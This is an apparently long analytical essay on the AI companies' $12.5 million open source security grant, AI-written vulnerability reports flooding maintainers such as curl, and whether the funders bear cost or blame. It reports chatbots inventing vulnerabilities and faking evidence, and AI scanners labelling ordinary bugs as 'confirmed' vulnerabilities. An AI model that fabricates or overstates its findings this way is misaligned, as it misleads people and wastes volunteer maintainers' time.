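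In Google's post, Kotsovinos and Flynn praised Big Sleep and CodeMender, two Google DeepMind AI tools that respectively find and fix vulnerabilities, for their work on software as complex as the Chrome browser. But they described them as tools that Google used internally to protect its own systems. They extended Sec-Gemini, a research initiative, to open source projects instead, and maintainers had to fill in a form to express interest. In the Linux Foundation release, Flynn said only that Google would keep building on its work to give maintainers such capabilities.

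Parts of the AWS post read like advertising. AWS described Amazon Bedrock (a service for running AI models), the coding tool Kiro, and a set of agents for software development and security, then said that the new investment would help to "extend the power of AI" across open source. It did not offer maintainers any of these products for free in the post. AWS also wrote that responsibility for fixing code should not fall entirely on overwhelmed maintainers, and unlike the other funders, it stated how much it was contributing.

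The larger offers of AI tools came in April. OpenAI said its free security scanning had reached over 1,000 open source projects. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for Claude Mythos Preview, alongside $4 million in donations (the $2.5 million already discussed and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation). That is up to $25 in credits for each dollar in cash, although large companies such as Apple and Cisco could also use the credits on their own software.

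Zemlin wrote that Project Glasswing was designed to give maintainers these tools for free, and that the tools would be widely adopted only if they were free. Anthropic's terms were narrower, with credits that would cover substantial use during a research preview. After that, participants could buy access at $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens. Maintainers could apply for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

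## What the critics said in March 2026, and whether the funders caused the flood

The clearest accusation that the funders had helped cause the flood came on 19 March 2026, two days after the announcement, in an It's FOSS article by Sourav Rudra. The headline was about AI companies paying to fix "a Problem Their Tools Helped Create". Rudra's main evidence was curl, which ended its bug bounty after a year of false reports and another 20 submissions in the first weeks of January. He also wrote that AI tools were producing findings, both real and hallucinated, faster than maintainers could deal with them.

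In the same It's FOSS article, Rudra called the grant "a step in the right direction" and hoped it would set a precedent, but he also wrote that the "deep-pocketed AI giants need to do better". The weak point in his argument is the word "their", because what happened to curl shows that people used AI to write false reports, but not whose AI they used.

The French technology site Clubic also held that the funders had helped to create the surge they were now paying to relieve.

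Tux Machines (2026) attacked the Linux Foundation more than the AI companies. In a post there on 29 March, Roy Schestowitz listed recent articles from Techrights, his other site. In one headline, Techrights said that Microsoft and others "Pay 'Linux' Foundation to Promote Slop". The post didn't mention the grant or the sum, but Schestowitz probably meant the grant. It was twelve days old, Microsoft was one of the donors, and in a headline from about 26 April, Techrights said Microsoft had paid the foundation weeks earlier to advance slop "in the Name of 'Security'".

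In that April headline, Techrights also attributed the removal of over 100,000 lines of code from Linux to AI-written bug reports. The payment came first, but that doesn't show that it caused the removal. The money was for handling reports, and nothing in the headline suggests that the donors had anything to do with sending them.

Schestowitz uses "slop" for AI products in general, including Anthropic's Claude, and not just for false reports. He complains that the Linux Foundation sells its good name to its donors. That complaint would apply even if chatbots had never invented a vulnerability, so it adds little to the argument about whether the funders caused the flood.

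On 12 May Schestowitz (2026) repeated the complaint, this time about Project Glasswing, and called the foundation a marketing company. His article is more useful for the messages it reprints, which Akira Urushibata had sent to a free software mailing list. Urushibata wanted to know how the foundation decides which projects are critical. Its "Top 30" list of essential projects had 46 entries, with Flutter, a toolkit for building apps, in second place and Godot, a game engine, in eighth. The list had little in common with the packages that users of Debian, a Linux distribution, most often install. The foundation ranks projects with an OpenSSF formula that weights signals differently, and Urushibata could not find the weights the foundation had used.

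It is also fair to ask this about the grant, because Alpha-Omega set targets for helping "critical" projects but published no criteria for choosing them. However, Debian's figures cover only what Debian users install, and a project can matter a great deal to phones or cloud services without appearing in them. Urushibata also suspected that somebody had adjusted the weights to put the Linux kernel near the top, but described this as a guess.

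The Stack's *7 tech companies worth trillions pledge $12.5m to open source security* criticizes the grant mostly through its headline, which contrasts the companies' worth with the amount they pledged. The picture below it shows an actor playing Ebenezer Scrooge, Dickens's miser. The article's introductory line refers to maintainers "being buried in AI-generated bug report slop" without mentioning who generated it.

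Other reactions were milder. ITPro's *Big tech is clamping down on open source ‘AI slop’ reports* describes the same companies as fighting the problem. Eli Woodward of the threat-intelligence company Team Cymru told IT Brew on 23 March that the money was "a strong signal" that open source security now counted as critical infrastructure. Woodward thought individual vulnerabilities were only part of the challenge, and that the larger gaps included maintainers' lack of time and poor knowledge of which components depend on which.

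Greg Kroah-Hartman, the Linux kernel maintainer, told IT Brew for the same article that he hoped the grant might pay for bug-fixing tools that developers could run on their own machines. This would avoid one of the problems with the grant, because a project that runs its own model doesn't return its money to a donor in fees.

In late March, LWN highlighted a post on the blog sockpuppet.org whose author admitted to having had "mixed sympathies" for open source developers after 18 months of complaints about slop reports. The author worried instead that a flood of good AI-written reports was coming, along with working attacks, and that nobody was ready.

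### What the funders said about the cause

Two statements in the Linux Foundation's release help the critics. Stormy Peters, who runs open source strategy and marketing at AWS, said that "the same advanced models creating these challenges can also solve them". Kroah-Hartman spoke of "the problem that AI tools are causing today on open source security teams".

Peters came closer to an admission than any other funder's representative, and her words carry some weight because AWS sells access to AI models. But two sentences earlier, she talked about AI transforming "vulnerability discovery", so the challenges she meant must include models that find real flaws. A company that sells AI is partly boasting when it says that AI finds flaws faster than people can handle them.

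Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer and a foundation fellow, was blunter, but he was not speaking for a donor, and he blamed "AI tools" without naming any company. The foundation still printed his remark in the same release as the donors' quotes, so it evidently saw no need to hide it.

The other donors talked about AI as something happening to the industry, and none of them discussed whether their own products had written any of the reports. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich said that AI was accelerating both software development and the discovery of vulnerabilities, and that "the industry must step up". Vitaly Gudanets of Anthropic wanted to help maintainers "address threats at scale". Both of Google's representatives called open source security "a shared responsibility". GitHub's Kyle Daigle hoped to prevent burnout, and OpenAI's Dane Stuckey praised maintainers for their extraordinary contribution.

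The companies' separate posts are similar. Kotsovinos and Flynn began Google's by saying it had supported open source for more than 20 years. AWS promised to help with "the new security challenges that come with ubiquitous AI", but AI is ubiquitous partly because AWS and the other funders sell it. Mark Ryland, one of AWS's security directors, did acknowledge in comments published by ITPro that many of the reports were "of very low quality".

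None of these statements includes figures, so they can't establish how much of the flood came from the funders' products. They do narrow the disagreement, because the funders accept that AI has sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities, and AWS accepts that it has also produced a lot of rubbish. The funders left open whether any of this makes them responsible.

### From an AI model to a maintainer's inbox

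Whether the funders caused the flood depends partly on what "caused" means. A company may have made the false reports possible, may have been able to prevent them, or may deserve the blame for them. These can be true of different parties, as with email spam. The inventors of email made spam possible, and mail providers could have filtered it sooner, but most people blame the spammers.

A typical false report passes through five steps on its way to a maintainer, and the funders control only some of them.

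| Step | Who controls it | The funders' part |
|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model | AI developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI develop models; AWS and Microsoft sell access to models |
| Someone builds a chatbot or agent that uses it | AI companies and independent developers | Large for chatbots; no known part in the original OpenClaw |
| A person submits the output without checking it | The sender | Indirect, through marketing and product design |
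| A bounty offers money for valid reports | The project and whoever pays the rewards | No known part in curl's flood |
| Nobody screens the report before the maintainers read it | Reporting platforms and projects | GitHub runs a reporting system, but curl used HackerOne throughout 2025 |

The comparison with spam understates the AI companies' responsibility for the first two steps. An email program only delivers what the spammer writes, but a chatbot makes up the false claims itself. A chatbot very likely wrote the HTTP/3 report that curl received in May 2025, and the sender may not have known how to fake the debugger session in it. If so, the chatbot's developer supplied the means to fabricate evidence as well as a faster way to write.

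The sender carries out the third step, where a false report is easiest to stop. Anyone can search curl's public code for the name of a function, and doing so would have shown in about a minute that the HTTP/3 report was false. But the sender has to know that chatbots invent functions and think to check. The people Christopher Robinson described to Axios, who couldn't answer questions about their own reports, may not be able to tell a real finding from an invented one, and the chatbot's confident tone can make this harder.

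A bounty gives people a reason to submit reports that may be false, but the flood did not depend on bounties. At least one project that had never offered rewards reported a steep rise, and several that did offer them saw none. Ending every bounty would probably have reduced false reports without stopping them.

Many projects have tried to protect themselves by writing guidelines for AI submissions, as Ryland pointed out, and some have stopped accepting outside contributions. Axios reported that others ban anyone who sends a bad AI-generated report. These measures work best against people who read the rules and care about their accounts. A filter that rejected all AI-written text would also reject real discoveries by people who had used a chatbot to improve their English.

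Of the funders, GitHub has the most control over this step because it runs a system through which projects receive private reports. It could have made the improvements it announced in March sooner for projects that already relied on that system, and it is reasonable to criticize the delay. But GitHub could not have protected curl, the critics' main example, because curl received its reports through HackerOne until the end of January 2026, and by then the worst year was over.

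The companies behind the chatbots could have acted before false reports reached maintainers. When a user asks a chatbot to find a vulnerability in curl, it could describe any finding as unconfirmed until someone has reproduced it, and explain how to do that. This would help most with people who sincerely believed they were helping the project, but little with those who only wanted the reward, since they could delete the warning or switch to another chatbot. A company could also measure the problem by asking its model to find flaws in code that experts believe is sound and counting how often it invents one.

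It is hard to dispute that the funders could have reduced the flood, but saying they could have prevented it is too strong. How much they could have reduced it is unknown. That depends on how many senders were sincere, and the best evidence is Stenberg's impressions of the people he banned.

### Which models wrote the false reports

No one appears to have published a count of false reports by AI model. The clearest case is the autumn 2023 report, whose sender told curl that they had used Bard, Google's chatbot. If the sender was telling the truth, a funder's product wrote at least one false report. Nobody outside the companies knows which models wrote most of the others.

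curl's own records can't fill the gap. Stenberg's signs of AI writing suggest a chatbot without identifying which one, and the question on curl's submission form was about whether the sender had used AI, not which product. heise online did name Claude Code, but only in connection with change requests.

It is still possible to estimate the chance that none of the AI slop sent to curl came from a funder's model. In the first half of 2025 curl received about two reports a week, and Stenberg estimated that a fifth of them were AI slop, which makes roughly ten over the six months. If the funders' models accounted for only half of all chatbot use, and each sender picked a chatbot independently, the chance that none of the ten came from a funder's model would be about one in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). If the funders' share was 30%, the chance would be about 3%.

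These shares are invented, and one person may have sent several of the reports. But the funders include the makers of some of the most widely used chatbots, so their products very likely wrote some of curl's false reports, and probably most of them. Rudra's headline, with its modest "helped create", is therefore very likely true. This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI, Google or Anthropic contributed most, so a critic who singles out one of them is guessing.

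The companies may be able to find out, because curl has published many of its false reports in full. A company that still holds the relevant conversations could search them for matching text. Privacy rules would limit what it could reveal about individual users, but a total would not identify anyone.

### Without the seven funders

Would curl have received fewer security reports in 2025 if all seven funders had closed their AI products to the public at the start of that year?

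Without the funders' models, open source maintainers would probably have received fewer false reports, but still many. Even a weak model can write a false report, because the report only needs fluent English and a plausible use of technical terms. Bard could manage that in 2023. By early 2025 Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek, none of which contributed to the grant, had released open-weight models. These are trained models that the developer publishes, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer can't take it back.

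Suppose, as an invented example, that people use the funders' models to write 80 of every 100 false reports. If those models disappeared, and half of these people switched to rivals' models while the other half gave up, there would be 60 false reports, all written with rivals' models. The total would fall by only 40%, even though the funders' models had produced 80% of the original reports. If only one company withdrew its models, almost all of its users could switch to another well-known chatbot, and the total would hardly change.

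This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic or Google could have ended the problem alone, but a much weaker one to the charge that they contributed to it. If five factories pollute a river, each owner can truthfully say that the water would still be dirty without their factory, but accepting that as an excuse would mean that none of them had polluted the river.

The argument is also weaker for earlier years. The funders' models had plenty of substitutes in 2025, but far fewer in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and made chatbots a mass product. Many of the rivals that could have replaced the funders' models came out during the race that followed. Without the funders, somebody else would presumably have built popular chatbots eventually, but maintainers might have had a few more years to prepare. That delay would have greatly helped people who do the work in their spare time.

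The funders matter more for reports of real flaws, which were already part of the surge when the Linux Foundation announced the grant. On 3 April Willison (2026) quoted Kroah-Hartman as saying that the earlier slop "didn't really worry us", and that about a month before, "the world switched" and the reports became good. The kernel has a bigger team than most projects, so the slop may have worried other maintainers more. Almost any model can invent a flaw, but finding a real one in code that experts have studied for years takes a strong model. It would therefore have been harder to replace the funders' best models with an older or weaker rival.

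But it makes less sense to blame the funders for the real reports. The flaws were in the code before anyone used a model to examine it, and reporting them privately helps the project, though it takes up maintainers' time. The main exception is when a company sends a small project more real reports than it can handle and leaves the volunteers to write all the fixes. Stenberg accused a company of something like this but didn't name it, so his accusation isn't evidence against any particular funder.

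Kroah-Hartman's "problem that AI tools are causing" therefore covers two problems, false reports and true ones. The funders' models were probably a common source of false reports, although rivals' models could have supplied many of them. The funders' models made more difference to the number of true reports, where the complaint is about workload rather than carelessness.

### Who should pay

AI companies can reply that other people made the decisions that did the damage. These people asked an AI for a vulnerability and submitted the answer without checking it, and some hid their use of AI when curl asked about it. Curl had also chosen to offer strangers money for reports. Stenberg had more reason than most to be angry with the AI companies, but he put most of the blame on the people who sent the reports.

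This is convincing for people who knew they might be wasting someone else's time, but less so for those who believed the chatbot, because their mistake was to trust a product that its maker had promoted as knowledgeable. The companies also could not say for long that they had no warning. The Bard case dates from 2023, and by the time curl ended its bounty, Stenberg had been writing publicly about false AI-written reports for two years. After that, a company that marketed its chatbot to people who wanted to find security flaws could predict that some of them would use it to send false reports.

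The critics answer that whoever profits from a product should pay for the harm it does to other people. This is the "polluter pays" principle from environmental policy, and it doesn't require proof that the polluter did anything wrong. Jeff Geerling had made much the same demand in February. The price of a chatbot subscription doesn't include the hours a security team spends investigating an invented buffer overflow, so the burden falls on the maintainers unless somebody makes the company pay for that time.

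The principle is harder to apply here than to a factory. An inspector can measure what a factory discharges, but nobody has measured how many false reports came from each model. The principle would also cover companies that gave nothing in March, including the developers of open-weight models, who may earn nothing when a stranger runs a copy. The funders make almost nothing from an individual false report, and any profit they make comes from selling a general product that most people use for something else. These difficulties don't excuse the funders from paying, but they make it hard to say how much each one owes.

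Another argument for making the funders pay is that they depend on open source software, and this holds even if their models never wrote a false report. AWS described secure open source projects as "the foundation on which we deliver the cloud services" that its customers use. On this view, the grant is like a contribution to road maintenance, and the heaviest users should pay the most. The argument applies to AWS as much as to OpenAI, although the evidence about false reports points more towards the companies that make popular chatbots.

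The two arguments imply different payments. If open source is like a road that AI companies use, they owe money every year, however many false reports there are. If false reports are like pollution, the companies owe more when there are more of them, so they can save money by reducing the number of nonexistent flaws their chatbots report. The March grant was a fixed sum, regardless of the number of false reports, so it gave the funders no financial reason to improve their products.

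## How $12.5 million compares with spending on AI and with the work to be done

Several critics also objected to the size of that fixed sum. The Stack compared it with the wealth of companies "worth trillions", and Clubic compared it with the money going into AI. Market value is a poor measure because it is what investors would pay for a company's shares, and the company can't spend it. Capital spending, the money a company puts into long-lasting assets such as data centres, is more useful because the company does spend it each year, and for several of the funders much of it now goes on AI.

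### The funders' capital spending

When the Linux Foundation announced the grant, Google's parent company, Alphabet, expected to invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, according to Google's *Q4 earnings call*. In February, Amazon had announced a plan to invest $200 billion that year. The two companies therefore planned to spend at least $375 billion in 2026. The grant was about 0.003% of that, or about 17 and a half minutes of their spending.

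The pace has increased since then. Amazon raised its plan to $220 billion in July and kept to that figure in October, as D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported for the Associated Press. It had spent $128 billion in 2025. In the third quarter alone Amazon's capital spending was $75.9 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of the earnings call on a Chinese financial news site. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the same three months, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. That gives:

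**$127.3 billion ÷ 132,480 minutes in the quarter = about $961,000 a minute**

**$12.5 million ÷ $961,000 a minute = 13 minutes**

Those are only two of the five corporate groups behind the grant, so the true figure for all five is lower. But adding up what each group spends on AI would count some machines twice. OpenAI rents computing power from AWS, so some of Amazon's new data centres serve OpenAI, and the total would include both Amazon's construction costs and OpenAI's rent.

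It is fairer to compare a company's gift with its own spending. AWS gave $2.5 million, which is $1 for every $88,000 that Amazon planned to invest in 2026, or six minutes of that investment. Amazon would install about 26 AI chips in that time, based on the rate of about one every 14 seconds that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave investors.

Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites, so not all of it is spending on AI. Amazon attributes the recent increase in its spending on property and equipment primarily to AI, so that increase is a narrower measure. In the 12 months to the end of September, the company took in $168.3 billion from its operations and had a free cash flow (what remained after it bought property and equipment) of minus $42.4 billion (Amazon, 2026). It therefore spent a net $210.7 billion on property and equipment, $94.8 billion more than in the previous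 12 months. Spread evenly over the year, that increase would match AWS's gift in about 14 minutes.

### Ability to pay

The critics are right that the funders could have afforded more. Amazon and Alphabet were both very profitable in the third quarter. Amazon's net income was $20.7 billion, and at that rate it earns $2.5 million in 16 minutes. It could be argued that both companies are short of cash. Alphabet's free cash flow was also negative in the quarter, and it sold $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes (a form of debt). But the two companies used up their cash because they chose to build data centres faster than their income allowed.

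However, capital spending is a poor guide to how much the companies ought to have given. Companies build data centres to earn money, and AWS's sales rose 39.3% in the third quarter, to $46 billion. Nearly all of these data centres would exist even if nobody had ever sent curl a false report. The comparison also changes for reasons unrelated to maintainers. When Amazon raised its planned capital spending by $20 billion in July, AWS's gift fell from $1 for every $80,000 of that spending to $1 for every $88,000, although it would still pay for the same amount of work.

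A larger percentage would not automatically be a sensible amount either. If Amazon alone had given 0.1% of its planned capital spending, its gift would have been $220 million, about 31 times what Alpha-Omega spends in a year and more than three quarters of what the entire Linux Foundation expected to spend in 2025. Alpha-Omega's small leadership team would have struggled to spend that much well. The work to be done is a better basis for judging whether $12.5 million was too little.

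### Dividing up the grant

The grant was large by the standards of open source security. According to the Linux Foundation's figures, it was more than half of what Alpha-Omega had given in its first four years, and would pay for about 44 more grants of the same average size. It was about one and a half times what the foundation expected to spend on the Linux kernel in 2025. These comparisons somewhat overstate the funders' generosity, because they also reflect how little money there was before.

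The grant looks much smaller when divided among the people it was supposed to help. The table uses several counts of them, including Alpha-Omega's two targets. Michael Winser's figure of "hundreds of thousands" of projects must mean at least 200,000. GitHub says over 280,000 maintainers on its platform are eligible for its free services.

The last two columns are based on the assumptions that an hour of a maintainer's time is worth $100 and that triage takes 3 person-hours per report. The triage time is within the range that Daniel Stenberg gave for curl.

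| Recipients | Amount each | Working time it buys | Reports it would triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 most used projects | $25,000 | 250 hours | 83 |
| 1,300 Linux Foundation projects | about $9,600 | 96 hours | 32 |
| 10,000 critical projects | $1,250 | 12.5 hours | 4 |
| 100,000 maintainers | $125 | 75 minutes | less than half of one |
| 200,000 projects | $62.50 | 38 minutes | about a fifth of one |
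| 280,000 maintainers on GitHub | about $45 | 27 minutes | about a seventh of one |

The table shows the grant's limits, although nobody proposed equal shares and Alpha-Omega has never divided its money that way. The grant could pay for a useful amount of people's time at several hundred projects, perhaps a thousand. Spread across the 10,000 projects in Alpha-Omega's own target, it would pay for about a day and a half of work on each. Any further help for those projects would have to come from shared software and guidance.

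### Engineers and triage

Alpha-Omega has often spent its money on security engineers. If it does so again, and each engineer costs $250,000 a year including taxes and equipment, the grant pays for 50 engineer-years, which could be 50 people for one year or ten for five. The $250,000 is an assumption, and the actual cost varies a lot by country. If the fund keeps 9% for its own costs, the most it has kept in the past, the total drops to about 45 engineer-years. Ten engineers for five years would be a serious team, particularly if each worked on something that thousands of projects depend on, such as a package registry, but they couldn't read every project's reports.

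At $100 an hour and 3 person-hours each, a report costs $300 to triage, and the grant would cover about 41,700 reports. It would cover about 83,300 at Stenberg's lowest figure of 1.5 person-hours per report, and about 10,400 at his highest, 12 person-hours. The hourly rate may be too low. An engineer who costs $250,000 and works 1,800 hours a year costs $139 an hour, and at that rate the grant would cover about 30,000 reports at 3 person-hours each.

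It is possible to make a rough estimate of how many reports need triage. If each of the 500 most used projects got 2.5 a week, in line with Christopher Robinson's estimate for popular projects before the surge, they would receive 65,000 a year between them:

**500 projects × 2.5 reports × 52 weeks × $300 = $19.5 million a year**

At that rate the grant would last less than eight months. If the number of reports doubled, the annual cost would be $39 million and the grant would last less than four months.

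The estimate may be too high, because some of the 500 projects are probably libraries that do one small thing and rarely get a report, and some maintainers have employers who already pay for this work. But it leaves out the cost of writing fixes, which may take longer than triage when a flaw is real. It counts both true and false reports, which is reasonable, since AWS itself wrote that in either case the need to respond quickly was becoming "an industry-wide issue".

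If the grant was meant to pay for triage at the most important projects, the critics have a good case that $12.5 million was too little, regardless of capital spending. The capital spending shows that the five groups could easily afford even the higher estimate of $39 million every year, which is about 0.018% of what Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026.

### Paying for the damage

The "polluter pays" principle calls for a different calculation, of what the false reports cost maintainers.

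curl is the only project with good enough records to try it on. Suppose it received 170 reports in 2025, slightly more than double its earlier yearly number, and that 20% of them were AI slop, as Stenberg estimated in July of that year. At $300 each, those 34 reports cost the team about $10,000 in time. For a much harsher estimate, take the top of his later range, with slop at 70% of submissions, and the full 12 person-hours per report. The cost is then about $143,000.

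The grant would cover a year of such damage at around 1,200 projects by the mild estimate, or at 88 by the harsh one. There probably weren't 1,200 projects as badly affected as curl in 2025, since the similar projects that HackerOne looked at saw no such rise in reports. The $12.5 million was therefore quite possibly more than the value of all the hours that maintainers had lost to AI slop by the end of that year. This is awkward for critics who say both that the funders should pay for the damage and that the sum was obviously tiny.

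The result is uncomfortable for the funders too, because it counts only lost hours, the part of the damage that is easy to price. It leaves out exhausted volunteers, unwritten features, and the loss of curl's bug bounty. The calculation also stops at the end of 2025, and a project that received 300 reports at once in early 2026 would face $90,000 of triage from that batch alone. The grant went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF for future work, so maintainers got nothing back for the hours they had already lost.

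### The price of finding flaws

The funders' spending on AI security research is more comparable to the grant than their spending on data centres. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, a single run of the company's automated system found 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and cost $1.2 million in API fees for using the AI model. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) put the cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability.

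The March grant would pay for ten such runs. If OpenAI contributed a fifth of the grant, as seems likely, then it spent almost half as much on one search of one project as it had given to help maintainers across open source. The full cost of the search was higher, because the API cost doesn't include staff or the development of the model. Linux users benefit from every flaw that somebody fixes before an attacker finds it, so the search was neither a waste nor a rival to the grant. But its cost gives a sense of what OpenAI considers a normal budget for a security research project.

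The search also creates work for human researchers, who still have to review the system's results, as Baba Aissa (2026) noted in *1 280 dollars pour dénicher et exploiter une faille du noyau Linux* for Numerama. At 3 person-hours each, reviewing 948 findings would take 2,844 hours, more than a year and a half for one full-time person, and cost about $284,000. At 12 person-hours each, it would cost about $1.1 million, nearly as much as the search. The lower estimate is probably closer, because OpenAI's system had already checked its own findings. How much of this work falls to maintainers depends on how much OpenAI's staff review before sending findings on.

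The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes the kernel's maintainers as being "completely overwhelmed", though in March Kroah-Hartman had said that the core team could cope. At three hours and $300 each, 2,000 vulnerabilities would cost $600,000 per release. A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so the total would be over $3 million a year, about a quarter of the grant. Three hours is probably too long for many of these, since the kernel team gives CVE numbers to many ordinary bug fixes, but the kernel is only one of the 1,300 projects that the Linux Foundation supports.

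Searching for vulnerabilities is likely to get much cheaper, but triage may not. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. None of the benchmarks involves finding security flaws, so applying the trend to OpenAI's run is speculative. If it did apply, the cost per vulnerability would fall from $1,280 to about $98 within a year, dropping below the $300 cost of triage after about seven months.

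The fund can spend the grant on searching for flaws or on people, and the choice affects how much the money can achieve. At the October 2026 price, $1 million would pay to find about 780 flaws. A year later, it would pay to find about 10,000, if the code still contained that many that were equally easy to find. If spent on triage, $1 million would cover about 3,300 reports in either year, unless AI tools also shorten the three hours each one takes.

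## How the reports changed from March to December 2026

The critics' main evidence was about false reports, which were probably already becoming rarer when the Linux Foundation announced the grant on 17 March. In the remark Willison quoted on 3 April, Greg Kroah-Hartman said the switch to real reports had happened "a month ago". That points to early March, or slightly earlier if he said it some days before Willison quoted him. In his April post *High-Quality Chaos*, Daniel Stenberg dated the change at curl to the project's return to HackerOne on 1 March. A month later he said it had started "maybe at some point in March 2026".

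Both men gave rough dates, so the order isn't certain. But the grant can't have caused a change that began before anyone could spend the money. The funders had presumably been discussing the grant for some weeks, while most maintainers were still complaining about false reports.

Curl had started to receive accurate AI reports well before March 2026. Stenberg dates the first to 11 August 2025, when the team behind Google's AI tool Big Sleep reported a real vulnerability. Google later helped fund the grant. Slop was at its worst in 2025, and for some months curl received both slop and accurate reports. In one week of December 2025, according to Stenberg, two of six reports were clearly AI slop and another described a real flaw.

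### curl without a bounty

The number of reports fell only briefly after curl stopped paying for them. By 18 April, curl was getting one every 20 hours on average, according to Stenberg's weekly email. This was about twice the rate in 2025. The share of reports that were valid had risen from below 5% to about 15% or 16%, slightly above its 2024 level.

| Period | New reports | Result |
|---|---|---|
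| 2025 | more than three a week | valid rate below 5% |
| Week to 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 confirmed vulnerability |
| Late May | more than one a day | 12 vulnerabilities awaiting publication |
| July | curl accepted none | – |
| Week to 23 August | a trickle | none confirmed |
| Several days from 17 October | about 10 a day | 13 awaiting publication |
| Week to 21 November | 8 | none confirmed |

The figures for single weeks come from Stenberg's emails of 11 April, 23 August, 24 October and 21 November. They vary so much that a quiet week is weak evidence of a trend. By 5 December most reports arrived on GitHub, which made them harder for him to count, but he wrote that there were still a lot of them.

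In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that slop had practically disappeared since the spring. curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports within a few months, and he thought all of them had involved AI. He also wrote in the slides for his 6 October talk that the slop rate "stays low".

One likely reason is that AI tools now often supply a working reproducer, a program that triggers the reported flaw. Stenberg says producing one used to be a hard part of a researcher's job and now takes a prompt or two. Writing and running a reproducer filters out many invented flaws before a maintainer sees them, even if the sender knows little about security. For example, the false HTTP/3 report of May 2025 described a crash in a function that curl doesn't have, so a test would have shown no such crash.

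curl was not the only project to notice the change. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon in April, people from 27 other projects said they were seeing the same trend, among them Firefox, Django, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. He called the poll unscientific, and people with the same experience had more reason to answer. Still, these are projects of very different sizes that do very different things.

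The reports also led to many confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted 81 in curl for 2026 by mid-November, while the bug bounty had produced 87 in almost seven years. In late May the team had projected 55 published vulnerabilities for the whole year. By 18 September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting.

Almost all of them were minor. The exception was curl's first high-severity flaw since October 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with the company's OSS Scanner, which searches open source projects for vulnerabilities, and reported it on 15 September. A maintainer who ignored AI-generated reports would have missed it. If someone uploaded data to a malicious server over HTTP/2, the server could in rare circumstances run its own code on that person's computer, although Stenberg thought a crash much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next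 release forward by two weeks.

### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Even at a valid rate of 16%, about five in six reports do not describe a vulnerability. Many describe a real bug that is of no use to an attacker. Stenberg said these made up about 43% of reports in 2026, before November. That leaves roughly 41% that fell into neither group, although the two figures cover slightly different periods. Some of those were duplicates, and others complained about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains.

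AI tools remain poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were documented limitations, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. In June, a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. By 12 June, the team was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability.

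The clearest figures come from a larger batch in November. A curl maintainer had enrolled the project in Anthropic's OSS Scanner, and on 5 November an automated email listed 45 security vulnerabilities. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, judged 36 to be just bugs, and found nothing wrong in another three cases. The fix proposed in the last finding would have replaced correct code with code that introduced the vulnerability the finding warned about.

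Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which was excellent by the standards of 2025. But only 11% were vulnerabilities, although the subject lines of the emails had described them all that way. The 11% is not quite comparable with the 16% from April, because curl had since tightened its criteria for low-severity vulnerabilities, and some flaws that the team would have confirmed in spring were classed as ordinary bugs in autumn.

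Disputes over whether a bug deserves a CVE number can take up time long after the bug is fixed. In December 2025 curl fixed a mistake in how it checked security certificates for hostnames that begin with a dot. The internet's naming system doesn't allow such names, so the team decided that the bug didn't deserve a CVE number. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the CVE catalogue. According to Stenberg, MITRE asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June before agreeing with the team.

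The kernel's guidance treats AI-found bugs as public because of duplicate reports, which also take up the curl maintainers' time. A duplicate may be accurate, detailed and hundreds of lines long, and someone has to read enough of it to be sure it adds nothing new.

In his slides, Stenberg describes the typical report as polished, professional and "often wrong about security". He says each report takes hours to days because better reports take longer to assess. In 2025 he gave a range of 1.5 to 12 person-hours.

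### Why better reports make more work

A fall in the share of false reports reduces the total work only if the number of reports stays about the same and the real ones take no longer to handle. Neither was true for curl. The table below compares a typical week in 2025 with one in spring 2026. The numbers of reports, the 2026 percentages and the 2025 valid rate are close to curl's own figures. The 20% share of ordinary bugs in 2025 and the working times are invented. The table assumes 3 person-hours to assess any report, 2 more to fix an ordinary bug, and 10 more to fix and document a vulnerability.

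| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Vulnerabilities | 5% | 16% |
| Ordinary bugs | 20% | 43% |
| Neither | 75% | 41% |
| Hours assessing reports | 10.5 | 21 |
| Hours fixing ordinary bugs | 1.4 | 6 |
| Hours fixing and documenting vulnerabilities | 1.8 | 11.2 |
| **Total hours per week** | **13.7** | **38.2** |

The share of reports that lead nowhere falls from 75% to 41%, but the total work almost triples. Even the time wasted on those reports rises slightly, from 7.9 to 8.6 hours a week, because the team receives seven reports a week instead of three and a half. The team spends about 34 hours for each vulnerability it finds and fixes, down from 78. But a team with 30 hours a week to spare would have coped easily in 2025, while in 2026 it would fall another eight hours behind every week.

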